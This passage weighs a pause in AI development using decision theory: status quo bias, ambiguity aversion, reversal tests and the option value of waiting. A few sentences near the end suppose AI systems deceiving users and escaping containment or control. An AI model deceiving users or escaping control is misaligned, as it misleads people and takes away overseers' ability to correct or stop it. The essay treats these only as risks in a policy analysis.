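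Bewley's decision maker may also accept a package of proposals when she would reject each one alone. Suppose that limits on training have a payoff of 10 if AI is dangerous and -5 if it is safe, while faster approval of new uses for existing models has a payoff of -6 if AI is dangerous and 8 if it is safe. She rejects each proposal because it might make things worse. If the payoffs can be added, the two together yield 4 if AI is dangerous and 3 if it is safe, so she accepts both. Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore still find a bargain they all prefer to the present policy.

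### A bias that resembles ambiguity aversion

Bewley started with people who cannot compare some options and assumed that they keep what they have. Ortoleva (2010), in *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion*, started with status quo bias instead. Under his main axiom, if a person would give up her current option for another, or likes the other at least as much when she has neither, then she strictly prefers the other once she has it. Together with more standard axioms, this implies that she acts as though she had a set of priors and gives up the status quo only for something better under all of them.

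In one version of the model, from a 2008 working paper by Ortoleva, the decision maker uses a single prior when there is no status quo and the whole set of priors when there is one. Suppose her single prior puts the chance of catastrophe at 25.5%, the middle of the range from 1% to 50%. Continuing is then worth 74.5 to her and a pause 60, so with no status quo she would continue. But if a pause is already in force, she considers the whole range, finds that continuing might be worth only 50, and keeps the pause. Anyone who saw only this second choice would call her averse to ambiguity, although she is neutral towards it when there is no status quo.

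The status quo can also make her appear to like ambiguity. If she rates a pause at 80, she would choose it if there were no status quo, since 80 is more than 74.5. But if continuing is the current policy, she keeps it because it might be worth as much as 99.

Ortoleva proved a general result behind the first case, that having a sure thing as the status quo makes a person strictly more averse to ambiguity than she would be with no status quo. When the status quo is uncertain, the effect is mixed, and she may choose an ambiguous option over a sure one that she would have preferred with no status quo.

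This rule favours mild measures over drastic ones. Suppose a mild limit on training would reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth and lose only 0.05 in value. If there were no status quo, the person who rates a pause at 80 would choose the pause, because the limit is worth about 77 on her single prior. If continuing is the status quo, she chooses the limit. It is slightly better than continuing if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and almost 5 better if the chance is 50%, whereas the pause is worse than continuing if the chance is 1%. Measures like Anthropic's 14-day wait may appeal to some people for this reason, though companies have more obvious motives for preferring cheap measures.

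### Experiments with a status quo

Both models imply that someone who already has an ambiguous option may keep it when offered one with known odds. Roca, Hogarth and Maule tested this in three experiments with students at Leeds University Business School (*Ambiguity seeking as a result of the status quo bias*, 2006).

In the first experiment, 180 students imagined that they would win £10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and another held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Some students chose an urn. Others received a ticket for the unknown urn and then decided whether to exchange it for a ticket for the known one. A third group also received the ticket, but picked their colour before they heard about the exchange.

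The second experiment tested 78 students, with real money at stake. Each urn held 90 balls in three colours, and the gambles were worth £5 on average. In each session, the experimenters picked ten students at random and paid out on their choices. Some students received tickets for ambiguous gambles, while others picked their favourite from three such gambles and received a ticket for it. The third experiment repeated the second with 86 students, but presented the gambles as investments in a share whose recent record was either fully or only partly known.

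| Percentage who chose or kept the ambiguous option | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Ticket from the experimenter | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Ticket, after picking a colour or a gamble | 75% | 71% | 59% |

In the first experiment, owning a ticket turned a majority against the unknown urn into a majority for it. In the other two, the effect of simply receiving a ticket could have been due to chance, but the effect of choosing the gamble was too large to be due to chance. If the same is true of policy, a legislator who voted for the present approach to AI will be more reluctant to give it up than one who inherited it.

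Roca and colleagues suggest that anticipated regret explains part of the effect. A student who has picked red and then gives up her ticket may find out that red would have won. Anticipating similar regret could also make an AI executive reluctant to pause, since a rival might succeed with the project the executive gave up.

The design exaggerates the students' attachment to the status quo. They had to choose one urn and could not say that they were indifferent, so a very slight attachment could determine their choice. In the second and third experiments, students also chose between the same gambles with and without a ticket. Only 17% to 36% of decisions changed, depending on the group, and between 73% and 91% of those changes were in the direction of status quo bias.

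Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested the other combinations of known and unknown odds with 143 students at New York University. The students first chose between pairs of gambles. They then received one gamble, which paid $10 or $4 depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag, and decided whether to swap it for each alternative they had already considered. The last two digits of a stock index determined the contents of the bags with unknown odds, so the experimenters could not rig them.

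| Odds of the current gamble | Odds of the alternative | Increase in choices of the current gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 4 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Known | Unknown | 12 percentage points |
| Unknown | Known | 10 percentage points |
| Unknown | Unknown | 1 percentage point (could be chance) |

Where status quo bias appeared, students wanted the alternative to be worth about 5 or 6% more before they would swap. The bias was almost as large when they held the option with unknown odds as when they held the one with known odds, so it can work against ambiguity aversion as well as with it.

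The last row is a problem for Bewley's rule, which implies that people should be especially likely to keep the gamble they have when both are ambiguous, because neither is likely to be better under every prior. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people keep what they have because the options are hard to compare, and that a gamble with known odds and an ambiguous one are harder to compare than two gambles of the same kind. Their experiment did not test this directly.

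Other evidence suggests that people can favour the status quo when all the odds are known. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2020), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, asked each participant for a single decision between lotteries and found a strong bias. Some participants seemed to switch from avoiding risk to seeking it when the riskier lottery was the default. By contrast, the students in New York answered the same questions twice and may have tried to be consistent, which would have hidden a weaker bias.

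If status quo bias depends mainly on how hard the options are to compare, the AI debate should produce a lot of it, even if people regard both options as ambiguous. Pausing and continuing development are hard to compare because they are very different in who benefits, when, and what could go wrong.

### Missing information and the reluctance to act

The experiments with tickets and gambles concern what people own, but a pause also involves responsibility for harm. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), by Ritov and Baron, combined ambiguity with omission bias. Participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children, and participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

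A parent who wants the child to live should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9. Baron and Ritov later reported that those who showed this reluctance set an average limit of about 5, so they would refuse a vaccine about half as dangerous as going without it. The reluctance fell sharply when participants learned that the children the vaccine killed would have died of the flu anyway.

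Ritov and Baron then told some participants that the deaths from the vaccine would occur in a "risk group" of susceptible children, and that no test was available to identify them. They kept the overall probability of death the same. Suppose the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000 children overall. If nobody can tell which children are susceptible, it makes no difference to a parent whether every child faces that risk, or whether one child in ten faces a risk of 50 in 10,000 and the rest face none.

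Participants were nevertheless more reluctant to vaccinate when there was a risk group, and not simply because they assumed their own child belonged to it. Ritov and Baron concluded that people were misapplying the usually sensible habit of checking whether a child is at special risk before acting, since in this case nobody could find out.

The existence of a risk group for the flu itself made no difference. Missing information discouraged people from acting but did not make them worry more about doing nothing. If people think about AI in the same way, the two halves of the opening table are not independent. People will dwell on the unknowns of whichever option they see as the action, whether that is building superintelligence or pausing, where one unknown is which rivals would cheat. Ambiguity would then reinforce their existing view, and ambiguity aversion and status quo bias would conflict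 less often than the table suggests.

Ambiguity aversion could produce part of this asymmetry without any bias towards inaction. In a model by the economists Courbage and Peter, uncertainty about a vaccine's side effects or effectiveness always makes ambiguity-averse people less willing to be vaccinated, while uncertainty about the disease can make them more or less willing. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb also question whether the reluctance found in the vaccination studies is about omissions, and whether it is a bias.

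The answers do at least seem related to real behaviour. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which people who showed more omission bias in an imaginary vaccination decision were less likely to accept a free and convenient flu vaccination. A 1993 study of mothers found a similar link with resistance to a real childhood vaccine. But both links are between one vaccination decision and another, and those are much more alike than a decision about vaccines and a decision about AI.

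### From single bets to a shared decision

These experiments are a better guide to the direction of people's reactions than to their size. The Leeds students chose between gambles of about equal value with at most a few pounds at stake, so a small influence could change their choices. The outcomes of pausing and continuing could differ by millions of lives. Someone with a firm view of which is better will probably not abandon it because the other is the status quo, but undecided people are more like the students.

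Someone who bets on an urn many times can also expect good and bad luck to roughly cancel out, which is a reason to follow her best estimate each time, but nobody can average over several AI catastrophes. Ellsberg's player, who would act on a shaky estimate only for pennies, would presumably be more cautious about AI than about an urn. High stakes might also strengthen status quo bias, because there would be more to regret, so we cannot predict from the experiments whether ambiguity aversion or status quo bias would be stronger when they conflict.

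A particular official may not be averse to ambiguity. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known, although participants differed considerably.

The biggest difference is that many people have to make the decision about AI together. Suppose ten countries must all agree before a pause begins. Each has its own single estimate of the chance of catastrophe, between 1% and 50%, and values a pause at 60. None is averse to ambiguity or biased towards the status quo. The pause begins only if even the most optimistic country puts the chance above 40%. As a group, the countries therefore follow Bewley's rule exactly, with their ten estimates serving as the set of priors.

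The group would be as slow to end a pause as to start one if both required everyone's agreement. But if any country could withdraw on its own, one optimistic government could both prevent a pause and break one. Inertia would then protect continued development much more than a pause, whatever individual governments thought about ambiguity.

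## When favouring the status quo is a mistake

The ten countries in that example keep the present policy although none of them is biased towards it. Preferring the status quo is a mistake only if its merits don't justify the preference, and people usually disagree about those merits. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed two tests that can reveal a likely bias before people settle that disagreement.

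### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) considered a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Critics feared it would leave people bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons, and do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord asked whether it would then be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so. The critics must therefore believe that the present level of intelligence is better than anything slightly above or below it.

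The test has four steps:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, which a person thinks would make things worse.
2. Ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
3. If she says yes, ask her why no change in either direction would be an improvement.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The suspicion of bias arises because a quantity such as average intelligence could take many values, and only a few of them can be better than the values just above and below them. The current value is unlikely to be one of those few unless there is some explanation. For example, the size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because evolution would have weeded out worse proportions.

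A person can also pass the reversal test by favouring a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes giving parents more control over their children's genes, seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children. By contrast, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about the effects of much longer lives but said it would not want to shorten present ones. Bostrom and Ord complain that it never explained why the present lifespan should be the best.

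### Testing views on the pace of AI

If someone opposes both a law that would slow AI development by a tenth and a subsidy that would speed it up by a tenth, she has to explain why the present pace is best. That pace depends on the supply of chips, the mood of investors and what each company expects its rivals to do, and nobody chose it because it was good for society.

She might answer that competition has produced the right pace, much as evolution produced a heart of the right size. But evolution favours traits that help people to reproduce, whether or not they make anyone happy, and competition favours a pace that is profitable. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model in which companies adopt a dangerous technology too fast because other people bear part of the damage. She also has to explain why the best pace keeps changing. AI companies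 say that progress is accelerating, so anyone who thought the pace was about right in 2023 and still thinks so today must think that the ideal pace rose too.

Most supporters of a pause pass this test easily, since they think slower development would be better and faster development worse. People who want AI to develop as fast as possible pass just as easily. Passing means only that their view doesn't come from attachment to the current pace, and either group could still be wrong.

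Supporters of a pause have more trouble if the quantity is AI capability. If someone who wants to freeze AI at today's level doesn't think the world would be better off with only the models of 2023, she has to explain why today's level is the best one. She could reply that people have used today's models enough to know their main dangers, which is not true of models that don't exist yet. This is a good answer, but it would support waiting until people understand the next model rather than a permanent freeze.

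The test works best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord point out that a large change is harder to judge, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain one that is better than those on either side. The steps from today's AI to superintelligence and from the present pace to a complete halt are both very large. Someone can oppose both a halt and a doubling of the pace with little explanation, but opposing both a 10% cut and a 10% increase requires much more.

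### The double reversal test

A person may accept that the present level is not ideal and still think changing it would be too costly or dangerous. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for such cases, in which a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors offer a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and almost everyone would want it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than ever. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the authorities should poison the water again to prevent this.

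Nearly everyone says they would not undo the treatment once the poison is gone. People would then end up exactly where the treatment would have taken them if there had been no poison. Anyone who would accept the treatment and later refuse to undo it therefore has a strong reason to favour it even without the poison. In the decision whether to accept the treatment, "the status quo" means the present level of intelligence, while in the decision whether to undo it, the phrase means what happens if nobody interferes.

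The same test applies to AI. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories and will halve the pace of AI development for five years. Governments could offset this by funding better training methods that would double the pace. When the factories reopen, the pace will be twice what it is today unless governments ban those methods. A person who would fund the methods and later refuse to ban them has a reason to want them now, even without an earthquake. Most supporters of a pause would not fund them, so the test does not show that these supporters are biased towards the status quo.

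Reversing the story tests someone who opposes slowing down. In the reversed version, a lucky discovery doubles the pace for five years, and governments pass limits that bring it back to today's level. Once researchers have exhausted the discovery, the pace will fall to half of today's unless governments lift the limits. A person who would pass the limits and then leave them in place has a reason to support such limits today. If he would lift them, he consistently prefers the present pace, but he still has to explain what makes it so good.

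In a simpler case, nobody makes up for the earthquake. After five years, companies, schools and workers have adapted to AI that improves half as fast, and restoring the old pace would take public money. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests that a preference shows status quo bias if the person would lose it on learning that the option was not the status quo. An opponent of a pause who says that delay leads to deaths should therefore be willing to pay to restore the old pace, because the slower pace would still be leading to deaths. If he would rather leave things alone, he may have liked the old pace mainly because it was the current one.

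Many people would probably leave things as they are. Bostrom and Ord describe a 1991 study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of customers with reliable service preferred to keep it at its higher price, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it and only 6% chose the reliable service. Some of them may have bought generators or got used to power cuts, but it would be surprising if nearly everyone had started with the service that suited them.

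An earthquake that caused a worldwide chip shortage would slow every country, which a pause might not. Someone who opposes a pause only because rivals would ignore it could consistently welcome the shortage and refuse to pay to end it. The question therefore separates people who object to slow progress from those who object to slowing down while rivals continue. Researchers would also learn things during the five years, and their findings could change a person's mind.

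### Costs of transition

Americans might be better off with the metric system, but replacing every road sign, tool and textbook could cost more than it was worth. A person can give this reason without claiming that miles are better than kilometres. To check whether the trouble of switching is someone's real reason, Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with all the signs changed and every driver's habits adjusted. Anyone who still insists on driving on the left needs a reason other than the trouble of switching.

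Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate transition costs, which occur only once, while the benefits of a permanent change continue. If a change costs 5 and brings a benefit of 1 every year, its benefits equal its cost after five years. This argument is weaker for a temporary pause. Companies would have to stop their work and later restart it, so there are two transitions, and a six-month pause leaves little time for the benefits to make up for the costs. The benefits have to continue after the pause ends, for example because researchers have made later systems safer.

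Transition costs therefore rebut the charge of bias only if the person would accept the change if it were free and the costs exceed its lasting benefit. A company that has rented data centres and hired staff can fairly count the cost of leaving them idle, but it should not count money it has already spent and cannot get back.

### The value of existing things

Nebel defends some preferences for the status quo with a principle from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, called conservatism about value. According to this principle, people have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something as good or slightly better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. Cohen thought that people should similarly value works of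 art and institutions for themselves, and not only for the amount of good they contain.

A person who holds this view can explain why she opposes changes in both directions, because either might destroy something she has reason to keep. She can therefore pass the reversal test without claiming that the present is ideal. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the reason to preserve something may be weaker than the reasons for change. In the running example, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, continuing is worth 70 and pausing is worth 60, so the extra value of keeping existing things would have to exceed 10 to change the decision.

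Conservatism about value cannot defend the present pace of AI development, because people do not value a pace for itself. It better supports someone who wants to protect human professions, languages or ways of life that AI might displace. Letting developers continue could destroy what she wants to keep, so for her it is not the conservative option. But conservatism also applies to existing people. If AI would soon cure fatal diseases, a pause would let some people die, and later generations would not make up for their loss.

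The principle is controversial. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that it turns status quo bias into a moral theory. If people find the principle attractive only because they are biased, they cannot use it to show that they are unbiased. This objection is serious for art and institutions, where people may think the existing thing matters more merely out of habit, but it is much less convincing in the case of Job's children.

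Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends the bias differently, arguing that it probably has some lasting value because people evolved to have it. That could justify caution in familiar situations, where leaving things alone has usually been safe. But it has little bearing on AI, since our ancestors never faced anything like it, so evolution had no chance to adjust people's instincts to it.

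### Irreversibility and option value

Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep the status quo, because a change could turn out better than expected as well as worse. Irreversibility is a stronger reason, because a person who can undo only one of two choices may do well to make that one until she knows more.

Suppose again that continuing is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, while a pause is worth 60. With a 30% chance of catastrophe, continuing is worth 70, so it is better than a permanent pause. Now divide the decision into two periods. Developers pause during the first, and researchers discover whether AI would be catastrophic. In the second, developers continue if it would be safe and stay paused if it would not:

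0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88.

Pausing first is worth 18 more than continuing immediately. This difference, the option value, comes from the 30% of cases in which people keep the 60 instead of losing everything. The pause lets people find out which case they are in before it is too late, but it doesn't make AI any safer. If the delay reduces the value by less than 18, pausing first is the better choice, even for someone who thinks AI will probably go well.

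Researchers are unlikely to get such a clear answer, and some disasters may be reversible. Let *q* be the chance that research during the pause would reveal the danger if there is one, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. Let *s* be the chance that people who continued into a disaster could still recover and get back to 60. The two options are then worth

70 + 18 × *s* for continuing immediately, and

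70 + 18 × *q* + 18 × (1 − *q*) × *s* for pausing first, before subtracting the cost of delay.

The difference is 18 × *q* × (1 − *s*), which is the highest cost of delay that would still make a pause worthwhile.

| Chance that a pause reveals the danger | Chance of recovering from a disaster | Highest worthwhile cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 18 |
| 50% | 0% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.5 |
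| 50% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0% | 1.8 |

A pause has no option value if people would learn nothing during it, however terrible the disaster would be, or if they could always recover from the disaster. Someone who opposes a pause for either reason has an argument beyond attachment to the present policy. A supporter who argues only that extinction is irreversible still has to explain what people would learn during a pause.

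People can sometimes keep their options open without pausing. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should go to great lengths to maximise the options they will have if AI transforms society. But an option to pause is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time to pause.

### How ambiguity changes the value of waiting

Economists use the same reasoning to explain why companies postpone investments they can't reverse. The standard theory assumes the company knows the odds. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) worked out what happens if the company doesn't know the odds and judges each option by the worst reasonable prior, as in maxmin.

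In their simplest example, a company owns a patent and can build a factory to use it, now or a year later. Next year will bring either a boom or a slump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory costs 100 and cannot be resold. It earns 45 this year if the company builds now, and next year it earns 180 in a boom or 20 in a slump. If both are equally likely and there is no interest, building now is worth

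45 − 100 + 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 20 = 45.

A company that waits will build only if there is a boom, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (180 − 100) = 40. It should therefore build now.

There are two ways to make next year more uncertain. One is to increase the risk, so that the factory earns 200 in a boom and nothing in a slump, while the odds stay the same. The other is to make the odds ambiguous, so that any estimate of the chance of a boom from 30% to 70% is reasonable.

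| Situation | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 | 40 |
| More risk | 45 | 50 |
| Ambiguous odds | 13 | 24 |

Both changes make waiting the better choice, but for different reasons. More risk makes the patent more valuable, since the company can profit from a bigger boom and stay out of a worse slump. Ambiguity makes the patent less valuable, because the company now acts as though a boom were unlikely. But it lowers the value of building now by more, because a company that waits can still decide not to build, and it knows exactly what that is worth.

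Nishimura and Ozaki proved the same result for a company whose profits change continuously and which can build at any time. They assume a rectangular set of priors, which keeps maxmin consistent over time.

Suppose, in the AI example, that any chance of catastrophe between 10% and 50% is reasonable and that a pause would reveal whether continuing would cause one. In the worst case, continuing immediately is worth 50 and pausing first is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. The advantage of pausing first is therefore 30, compared with 18 when the chance was known to be 30%. Ambiguity aversion can thus make a pause more attractive even to someone who expects to resume development afterwards.

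This depends on knowing what the fallback is worth. A company that doesn't build a factory knows what it is left with, but people who stay paused may find that a rival is still developing AI. If that could reduce the value of staying paused to as little as 20, pausing first is worth only 60 in the worst case, and its advantage shrinks to 10.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman show that caution can be right even for someone who is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If so, it appears at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The more powerful the technology is by then, the greater the damage.

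People learn whether there is a flaw by waiting. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to appear. If nothing has gone wrong, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up once people are fairly confident that there is no flaw.

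A technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, but almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, because the technology is more powerful when the flaw appears. It also makes the distant future so rich that a short delay matters little. The result holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. When the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

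These long delays depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so people lose almost nothing by waiting in the early years. The model's formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years if growth rises by 0.6 points, or the first nine if it rises by 1.8. If AI systems could already cure diseases or do much of an office's work, people would lose far more by waiting through those years.

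The model is also about using a technology, not training more powerful versions of it. A pause on training is easier to defend in one respect, since people could keep benefiting from existing models, but harder in another. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if nobody builds a more powerful system, the absence of disasters is not evidence that it would be safe.

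### Learning by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans uses a model to show how much depends on that assumption. He distinguishes "lab learning", which needs only time, from learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

His model has two periods. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and does damage of 3 in each period if AI is harmful. Adopting AI in half the economy halves both, and gives people a 50% chance of discovering the harm before the second period. With no discounting, the best level of adoption in the first period is:

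| Chance that AI is harmful | If people learn nothing | If they learn by doing and can reverse it | If they learn by doing and cannot reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |

The planner who puts the chance at 35% expects to lose slightly by adopting AI in the first period. If she can reverse the decision, she adopts it anyway, because she will stop if it proves harmful and keep benefiting if it does not. If she cannot reverse it, she tries it in a little under half the economy. The more optimistic planner also becomes careful when adoption is irreversible. So people who begin on opposite sides can end up with similar policies once they account for learning and irreversibility.

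Gans (2024) thinks learning about a product in the lab works well for products such as drugs, but less well when the effects depend on how people behave. A test might show that AI demotivates students by making it too easy to cheat on assessments, without showing the better tutoring that schools develop later. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause on development, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

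The argument for learning from small experiments is persuasive for cheating, misinformation and lost jobs, which a society can survive and correct, but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone who might have learned from it. A small experiment is safe only if the harm also stays small, and a sufficiently capable AI might not stay inside the experiment.

### What a pause would teach

The argument for learning by doing is also weaker against a pause on training than it first appears. During the pause, people would still use existing models and learn how they affect schools, offices and elections, though they could not study the behaviour of models that had not been built.

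Critics of a pause think the knowledge that matters comes from studying more capable models. Amodei and Belrose made this objection about the models of 2023, and it could apply again if the most dangerous abilities appear only in systems stronger than today's. Safety methods that work on today's models could also fail on their successors, so a pause might give people confidence without making them safer.

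Supporters of a pause can reply that today's models are capable enough to learn from, as Amodei now accepts. If researchers cannot stop these models from deceiving their users, they have little reason to expect success with stronger ones. This reply shows that researchers would have useful work to do during a pause, but not that their findings would carry over to much stronger systems.

The best evidence would come from comparing successive models. Researchers could develop a way to prevent a problem found in one model, then test the same method unchanged on the next. If such methods usually kept working, researchers would learn a lot about future systems during a pause. If they usually failed, researchers would learn more by building stronger models in small steps, though they would also have less reason to trust those models.

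The timing of a pause affects what people can learn from it. Under Bostrom's late pause or Amodei's waiting period, researchers could study a finished system, but only if developers can contain it. A pause before training carries less containment risk, but researchers would probably learn less about the system people fear.

### Pauses that are hard to lift

Option value also requires that people can end the pause. With perfect learning, a pause that people can lift is worth 88, while one that becomes permanent whatever researchers find is worth 60. If the pause has a chance *z* of becoming permanent, pausing first is worth 88 − 28 × *z*, which is better than continuing immediately, at 70, as long as *z* is below about 64%. If the delay also lowers the value by 5, the limit falls to about 46%.

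A pause can get stuck for political reasons, such as a veto or officials' fear of blame, or because researchers cannot produce reassuring enough evidence. Suppose a planner puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, so she prefers a pause even if she will learn nothing. She will resume only if the chance falls below 40%. If research would reveal a real danger less than a third of the time, finding nothing will not bring her estimate below 40%, so she will continue the pause whatever the research finds.

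A fixed end date guards against political deadlock prolonging a pause, but if the evidence is still weak by then, developers would have to resume knowing little more than when they stopped. A pause that ends only when a condition is met avoids that danger but is more likely to become permanent. Which outcome is worse depends on how dangerous AI is, so neither design is neutral between supporters and opponents of a pause.

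### Facts that decide between pausing and continuing

Two people can agree on the chance of catastrophe and the value of every outcome but still disagree about a pause because they expect different things to happen during it. In the table below, the chance of catastrophe is always 30%. The top row gives one set of assumptions, and each later row changes only one of them.

| Assumptions | Value of pausing first | Value of continuing | Better option |
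|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that a pause reveals the danger, 10% chance of recovering from a disaster, 10% chance that the pause gets stuck, delay costs 3 | 74.9 | 71.8 | Pause |
| Only a 10% chance that a pause reveals the danger | 69.1 | 71.8 | Continue |
| A 50% chance of recovering from a disaster | 78.2 | 79.0 | Continue |
| A 40% chance that the pause gets stuck | 68.9 | 71.8 | Continue |
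| Delay costs 10 | 67.9 | 71.8 | Continue |

People can gather evidence on each of these points. Tests on successive models provide some evidence about what a pause would reveal. Accidents in which an AI system escapes control show how quickly developers notice and whether they can shut it down, though recovering from a small accident is weak evidence that they could recover from a large one. Earlier moratoriums give some idea of how often temporary restrictions become permanent. The harm from delay depends on how many illnesses AI is curing and how much of that work existing models could do.

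A fair way to check for bias is to ask people what evidence would change their minds. Someone who opposes a pause because they think it would teach us nothing should view it more favourably if safety methods start to carry over from one model to the next. Someone who supports a pause because they think people need time to learn should view it less favourably if a year of research produces little. If such evidence wouldn't change a person's view, their stated reason is probably not the one that matters to them. The real reason may be attachment to the status quo, or a moral conviction, such as the belief that nobody has the right to risk other people's lives without their consent.
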